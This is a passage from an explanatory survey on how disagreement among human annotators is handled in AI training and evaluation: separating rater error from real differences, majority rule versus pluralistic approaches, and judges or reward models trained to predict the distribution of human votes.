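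People can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. A one-point margin is wide on a five-point scale, and the annotators were rating similarity, not preference.

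### Asking for reasons

A rater who rereads a label and can't defend it has probably made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset on this principle, using 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset of sentence relationships described earlier. Four annotators relabeled each pair with one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

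| | Before review | Accepted by its author | Accepted by most of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators stood by 89% of their own explanations. Removing the labels that nobody still defended eliminated about a third of the extra labels (those beyond one per item), so both error and real variation were common. Review by the other annotators eliminated more, but it also brings back a kind of majority rule, because a reading that makes sense to only one person in four is rejected.

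The researchers chose sentence pairs that people had already disagreed about, and reading everyone's explanations may have persuaded some annotators to abandon a defensible view. The balance could also differ in preference data, where *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) interprets the causes found in *Diverging Preferences* to mean that pure error explains less than a quarter of the disagreements.

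Reasons can also reveal disagreement between people who chose the same label. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning in the same way was a better sign that two people's explanations would be similar than choosing the same label.

Developers may want to hand this review to a language model. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) gave a model a text and its label, asked it to label the text itself, and treated the original label as a possible error if the model didn't reproduce it. On emotions and moral judgments, the model reproduced pooled labels less often than individual annotators' labels, which suggests that pooling can produce labels that fit the text worse than individual ones. But this check lets a model decide which human opinions are reasonable, and a model that has lost a minority view may well flag that view as an error.

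### Looking for patterns among raters

Random mistakes shouldn't depend much on who the rater is, so disagreement that follows particular people or groups is a sign of real differences. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, using the VariErr reviews. Whether someone accepts a label should depend mainly on the item if there is a single truth, but on who is reviewing whose label if people hold different but stable views.

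The variance in acceptance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between reviewers, 0.23 between particular pairs of author and reviewer, and 0.02 between authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better than a shared one. The figures seem to support this only partly, because the variance between items was about four times the variance between pairs, and differences between reviewers may only mean that some people are stricter. With four annotators, none of these estimates is precise. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree because they learned the same shortcut.

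Annotators' reviews of their own work are more persuasive. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds that its author later rejected it were about a third lower. People seemed to regard their answers to ambiguous questions as sound even when others disagreed. (The measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves, which probably inflates the first figure.)

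*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) inferred each rater's unwritten safety rules from their labels alone. The labels came from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. A language model marked each conversation for factual features, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". A simple algorithm then found the combinations of features that led each rater to answer "unsafe", and the researchers compared these rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels.

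Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had said, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such responses safe, but the instructions didn't settle the matter. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but someone has to decide what the policy should be on changing the subject and asking follow-up questions.

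Demographic groups also differed. In one conversation, a chatbot replied kindly to a user who argued that the Earth is flat, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups had rules that flagged some conversations the overall majority had labeled safe, so a majority vote would erase those judgments.

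The method worked reasonably well in controlled tests, where its rules matched 71% to 83% of the labels from five AI annotators and identified which annotator was told to treat weapons as safe and which was told to treat drugs as safe. But the rules for each demographic group came from a majority vote within the group, so they also hide dissent within groups. And if the groups show no differences, that doesn't show that dissent is error, because every group may be divided in the same way.

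### Changing the guidelines

If annotators disagree less after developers clarify the instructions, the disagreement that disappeared probably came from the instructions. Even small changes in wording can affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed the task was the same. In the paper's own study of ten annotators, rewording changed agreement by about 0.07.

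This test can give a false result, because a guideline can also hide a dispute about values. If the DICES instructions had stated that changing the subject counts as safe, the raters would have agreed more often, but some would still have thought the policy was wrong. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear policy is often hard to distinguish from a conflict of values, since any clarification has to favor somebody's view. Asking raters whether they agree with the new rule, as well as whether they can apply it, would separate the two.

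### What to do with a real division

After developers remove the errors they can identify, they still have to decide how a model should handle the remaining disagreement. The main proposals lead to different answers for the two kinds of comparison in the running example.

| Approach | 60–40 item | 95–5 item |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Choose A for everyone | Choose A for everyone |
| Proportional representation | Keep A at 60% and B at 40% | Keep B at 5%, or less if some of the dissent is error |
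| Several reasonable answers | Present both A and B | Present B if it is reasonable, however few people hold it |

**Majority rule** makes the most sense for shared safety rules. A guard model has to either block a message or let it through, and a rule that protects third parties can't vary by user. Items that split 95–5 and 60–40 get the same label, but a panel of five finds the majority answer 99.9% of the time on the first and only 68% of the time on the second. A developer who wants to follow the majority therefore needs many more votes on disputed items.

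Majority rule is hardest to defend when the same people always lose. Suppose 100 people vote on the 20 disputed comparisons, and each vote splits 60 to 40. If the minority is a different random set of people each time, everyone loses about 8 votes. If it is always the same 40 people, they lose all 20 and the other 60 lose none. The vote totals are identical in both cases. Majority rule still makes sense when a decision has to be the same for everyone, because any alternative lets a smaller group decide for a larger one. Even then, it is worth keeping the individual votes so that someone can reopen the decision. But this argument doesn't justify majority rule for questions of taste or opinion, where people can have different answers.

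Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's policy. This protects minorities who consider something harmful, but not those who consider it acceptable, because the added rules can only expand what counts as unsafe. It could also lead to excessive refusals, as Qwen3Guard's simpler reward scheme did.

**Proportional representation** means trying to give each answer as often as people in the population do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model that does this distributionally pluralistic. The approach suits a model that labels training data for other models or simulates public opinion. It is less suitable for answering an individual user, who might get one answer today and the opposite tomorrow. It also preserves mistakes. If 5% of people get a factual question wrong, a model that matches them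 will be wrong one time in 20.

Both problems are manageable if developers preserve proportions in the stored labels instead of in each reply. They can estimate the slip rate from repeated questions, correct the split for it, and decide separately how the chatbot should answer. Correcting for a 5% slip rate would eliminate the minority on the 95–5 item but only shift the 60–40 item to about 61–39. Choosing which population to represent is harder, because a model that matches Americans may misrepresent everyone else. No label format can settle that, but recording who gave each vote lets later teams choose a different population.

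**Presenting several reasonable answers** is what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, after the range of views that a society considers acceptable to discuss. On the question about pets, the chatbot would explain why some people object to physical discipline and others accept it. The number of people who hold a view doesn't determine whether it belongs in the response, so a religious practice that 5% of people follow may qualify, but the claim that the Earth is flat wouldn't, however many people believed it.

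This gives a lot of power to whoever decides what is reasonable. If the same AI judges make that decision in every round, views can disappear from the acceptable range just as they disappear from the labels. Basing the decision on evidence from people would partly address this. For example, the range could include any view that doesn't depend on a factual error and whose holders still defend their reasons on review. Some cases would still be hard, but people could see which views were excluded and challenge those decisions.

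Some disputes can't be handled this way. If people disagree about length, for example, a response that contains both a short answer and a long one will be too long for those who prefer short answers. For such preferences, Sorensen and colleagues' third option works better. This is a steerable model, which adapts to the views or tastes a user asks for.

A model that gives balanced answers may still favor one side when it judges arguments. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions with two defensible answers, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and could call a question debatable. But when they judged two short arguments, one for each side, they usually preferred one, even though they could declare a tie.

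Some of this side-taking may be legitimate, because the judges considered the quality of the reasoning and one argument may have been better written. When GPT-4o judged only one-word answers, it became extremely neutral. But preference pipelines normally use full responses, so the stored label records one side as the winner, and the next model learns from that label even if the judge would have given a balanced answer when asked directly.

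## Judges trained to report a distribution of views

Most AI judges record one side as the winner because developers trained them to give one answer. Developers can instead train a judge on individual human votes, so that its probabilities estimate how people would split. (Asking for percentages in the prompt, covered earlier, requires no training, but it also gives the model no votes to learn from.)

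### Training on the votes

The procedure has four steps.

1. Several people label each training item. If three of five prefer response A, the target is (0.6, 0.4).
2. The judge processes the item, and the developers take its token probabilities for the permitted answers.
3. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the target, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.
4. On new items, which have no human votes, the pipeline stores the judge's whole distribution as a soft label.

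Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, used a loss with two parts. (This is a different Chen from the one in *When Synthetic Users Fail*.) With the weights that worked best, it is roughly

L = 0.8 × D(p‖q) − 0.2 × log q(modal answer)

The first part is the mass-covering divergence between the human votes, *p*, and the judge's probabilities, *q*. The second is ordinary training on the majority label, which they added for stability. Because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the real split, they also added an adversarial step. Before each update, the algorithm searches near the recorded split for a distribution that the judge fits worse, then trains the judge on it.

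They compared this method with training on majority labels alone. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the human votes, where lower is better, followed by accuracy against the majority label.

| Dataset | Untrained | Majority labels | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence relationships) | 2.08, 83.1% | 0.72, 92.6% | 0.31, 93.0% |
| MNLI (sentence relationships) | 1.77, 83.5% | 0.74, 89.2% | 0.23, 89.0% |
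| SummEval (summary ratings) | 4.94, 22.7% | 0.74, 45.8% | 0.52, 46.6% |
| MT-Bench (chatbot preferences) | 3.36, 62.0% | 0.83, 63.0% | 0.68, 63.6% |

On MNLI, the two trained judges are almost equally accurate, but one is much closer to the split in human labels. A developer who compared only accuracy would have wrongly picked the other, which scored a fraction of a point higher.

The gain is smallest on MT-Bench, the only preference dataset of the four. Without the adversarial step, it almost disappears (0.831, compared with 0.833 for majority labels). This is probably because some MT-Bench comparisons have only one human vote. A single vote gives a target of 100% for one answer, so both parts of the loss reduce to training on a hard label. The adversarial step then helps by making the judge less certain, but it adds no information about how other people would have voted.

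The majority-label part of the loss would be a problem if each new judge learned from its predecessor's distributions. Without the adversarial step, the loss for an item with a 60–40 split is lowest when the judge gives the majority label a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. The minority's share would then fall by a fifth per round, from 40% to 32%, 26% and 20%. The adversarial step offsets some of this effect. Chen and colleagues tried leaving out the majority-label part on two datasets. This made little difference to Qwen2.5's results but raised Llama 3.1's divergence on MNLI from 0.26 to 0.33.

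### Adjusting a frozen judge

Developers can also leave the judge's own weights unchanged. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, correct the judge's internal computation partway through. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which hands the next a long list of numbers called a hidden state. At one layer, their method replaces the hidden state *h* with

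h′ = h + V a(x)

*V* contains a few directions, usually eight, and *a(x)* sets how far to move along each one for item *x*. A small linear formula computes *a(x)* from the hidden state and the judge's original scores for the possible ratings. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce a new distribution. Training changes only *V* and the formula.

For ordered ratings, the loss is the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities with each person's rating. With only two options, it reduces to a squared error. On a 60–40 item, the average penalty is

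0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

which is lowest at q = 0.6. A judge therefore can't lower its expected penalty by exaggerating the majority. For unordered categories, they used cross-entropy.

They tested four judges on up to 14 benchmarks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance. This is the square root of the divergence used earlier, and its maximum here is about 0.83. The calibrator is the best method that adjusts only the judge's output probabilities. The last column shows results for their reimplementation of the training method from *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*.

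| Benchmark | Untrained | Calibrator | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 14 | 0.565 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.338 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.432 | 0.417 |
| HelpSteer3 code preferences | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.546 | 0.519 |
| ChaosNLI (tested on 100 raters per item) | 0.371 | 0.214 | 0.198 | 0.184 |

A judge that is certain of A on a 60–40 item is 0.40 away from the human distribution. But most of these benchmarks have only three to five ratings per item, and even a perfect judge would be about 0.20 away from the votes of three raters on that item, so part of the remaining distance is noise in the human data. ChaosNLI largely avoids this problem, and the improvement on it is clear.

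The calibrator alone achieved nearly 90% of steering's average improvement. Much of the original error was apparently general overconfidence, which is easier to fix than a failure to recognize which items people dispute. Steering trains about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning, but it requires access to the model's internals, so developers couldn't use it on a judge they reach only through a company's interface, such as GPT-4.1.

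ChaosNLI also gives the best evidence on how many ratings a judge needs. The researchers trained on about 18,000 items with five ratings each and tested on items with 100. Five votes give a poor estimate for one item, but the errors partly cancel across similar items. With only 100 training items, the calibrator did about as well as steering overall. The votes also have to come from the same kind of task. On seven benchmarks with five-point scales, steering had an average penalty of 0.473 when trained on the matching benchmark and 0.850 when trained on a different one, compared with 1.096 for the untrained judge.

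### Reward models and the Borda count

A reward model can also represent a range of views by giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed this in *Distributional Preference Learning* after studying how a standard reward model handles "hidden context", their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as differing aims.

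They proved that a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point each time a rater ranks it above another response. Here is an example with 100 raters and three responses, based on one of their proofs.

| Raters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
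| 10 | C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 120 | 130 | 50 |

A is the first choice of 60 people and beats each of the others 60–40. B still gets the most points, because 90 people prefer it to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three pairs gives B a 54% chance of beating A. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, preference training would then lead the chatbot to write B 81% of the time and A 19%. Pooling can therefore reverse a 60–40 majority, depending on which other responses happen to be in the dataset. (The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.)

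Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students who are mostly well-off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The majority gains slightly when the chatbot stops mentioning the grant, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college. No method can reliably recover that difference in stakes from comparisons alone.

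The simpler of their two distributional models predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the standardized gap to a probability. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 combined standard deviations. Unlike the methods above, this one can learn from a single vote per pair, because it infers the spread from the pattern of wins across many comparisons. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, reward models that predicted a spread identified disputed pairs better than standard ones did.

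Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on comparisons that raters had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim, so that the prompt would not reveal which aim applied. The responses themselves accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in the model's scores when the labels followed one aim, but only 53% when the labels mixed both. This drop was a correct sign that something was missing from the data. However, the mixture was artificial, and half of the labels came from an AI.

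They then ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions instead of the mean. A standard model trained on both aims preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of 187 test pairs. With their second model, which divides the score range into ten levels, the rate fell to 13.4%. The ranking rule penalizes responses that some raters would strongly dislike. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but if developers used it to select opinions for training, it would remove contested ones, much as a confidence filter does.

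### Models of individual raters

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, predicted each annotator's label separately. They gave one shared language model an output for each annotator and trained that output only on the items the annotator had labeled. On 27,665 social media posts labeled for hate speech by 18 annotators, the model predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels (F1 of 59.5 compared with 57.3). Variation among its outputs also tracked disagreement among annotators better than standard confidence measures did. The model worked less well for annotators who had labeled few items, and some outputs had no examples of hate speech to train on.

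*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to 17,280 annotators, most of whom had rated only 20 comments for toxicity. The developer chooses a jury, for example six women and six men, and the model predicts each juror's rating from the text and what it has learned about the juror and the groups they belong to. Its average error for individual jurors was 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. Because it predicts individual ratings, the model can also show disagreement within a group, which simulated personas tend to understate.

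More recent work tries to do this with fewer resources. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains one model per group. It reports better results than both majority labels and individual annotator models. The shared task in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) scores predictions of the overall distribution separately from predictions of each annotator's label. In one entry, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used the second kind of prediction to produce the first. They gave language models examples of one annotator's labels in the prompt, had them predict that person's other labels, and combined the predictions into competitive soft labels.

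### Whose distribution, and on which items

A trained judge can only reproduce the views of the people who voted. For SummEval, Chen and colleagues describe ratings from both experts and crowdworkers. Lyu and colleagues used only the expert ratings, because in 807 of the 1,600 records the five crowd ratings were identical copies. The two teams therefore appear to have trained judges on different human distributions for the same summaries. The copies could also explain some of the crowd's apparent reliability in the SummEval comparison described earlier. Neither group necessarily resembles the public, and more votes from the same pool would not change that. An annotator-level model allows underrepresented raters to be given more weight later, but it can't supply the views of people who never took part.

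A judge can also match the raters on average without identifying which items they dispute. Suppose a judge gives A 88%, the raters' average, on every comparison in the running example. It is off by 0.07 on the lopsided items and 0.28 on the disputed ones. Its mean distance is 0.112, only slightly below the 0.12 of a judge that always answers A with certainty.

Training can also make good predictions worse. Lyu and colleagues found that, for the quarter of HelpSteer2 items that the untrained judge had predicted best, training worsened 71% to 84% of the predictions, depending on the method. Chance probably inflates these figures, because with three or four ratings per item, some of the judge's best predictions were lucky matches.

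### What happens after the judge

These gains last only if the later steps use the distribution instead of taking the argmax. Several systems in this section themselves reduce the distribution to a single verdict, label or score. Jury learning returns the verdict of the median jury, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues take a majority vote over the annotators' predicted labels, and Liu and colleagues' *JudgeMoE* keeps only the expected score. Preference training can also undo the gains unless developers change it too, for instance by using soft preference learning.

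None of these papers tests its method over more than one round. In a second round, developers could train the new judge on the old judge's distributions, which would pass on the old judge's errors, or return to the original human votes. Steering more or less requires the original votes, because its correction is fitted to one model's hidden states and each new judge needs its own. Refitting to the votes would keep errors from accumulating on familiar kinds of items, but the poor transfer between benchmarks suggests that each new kind of prompt would need fresh votes.
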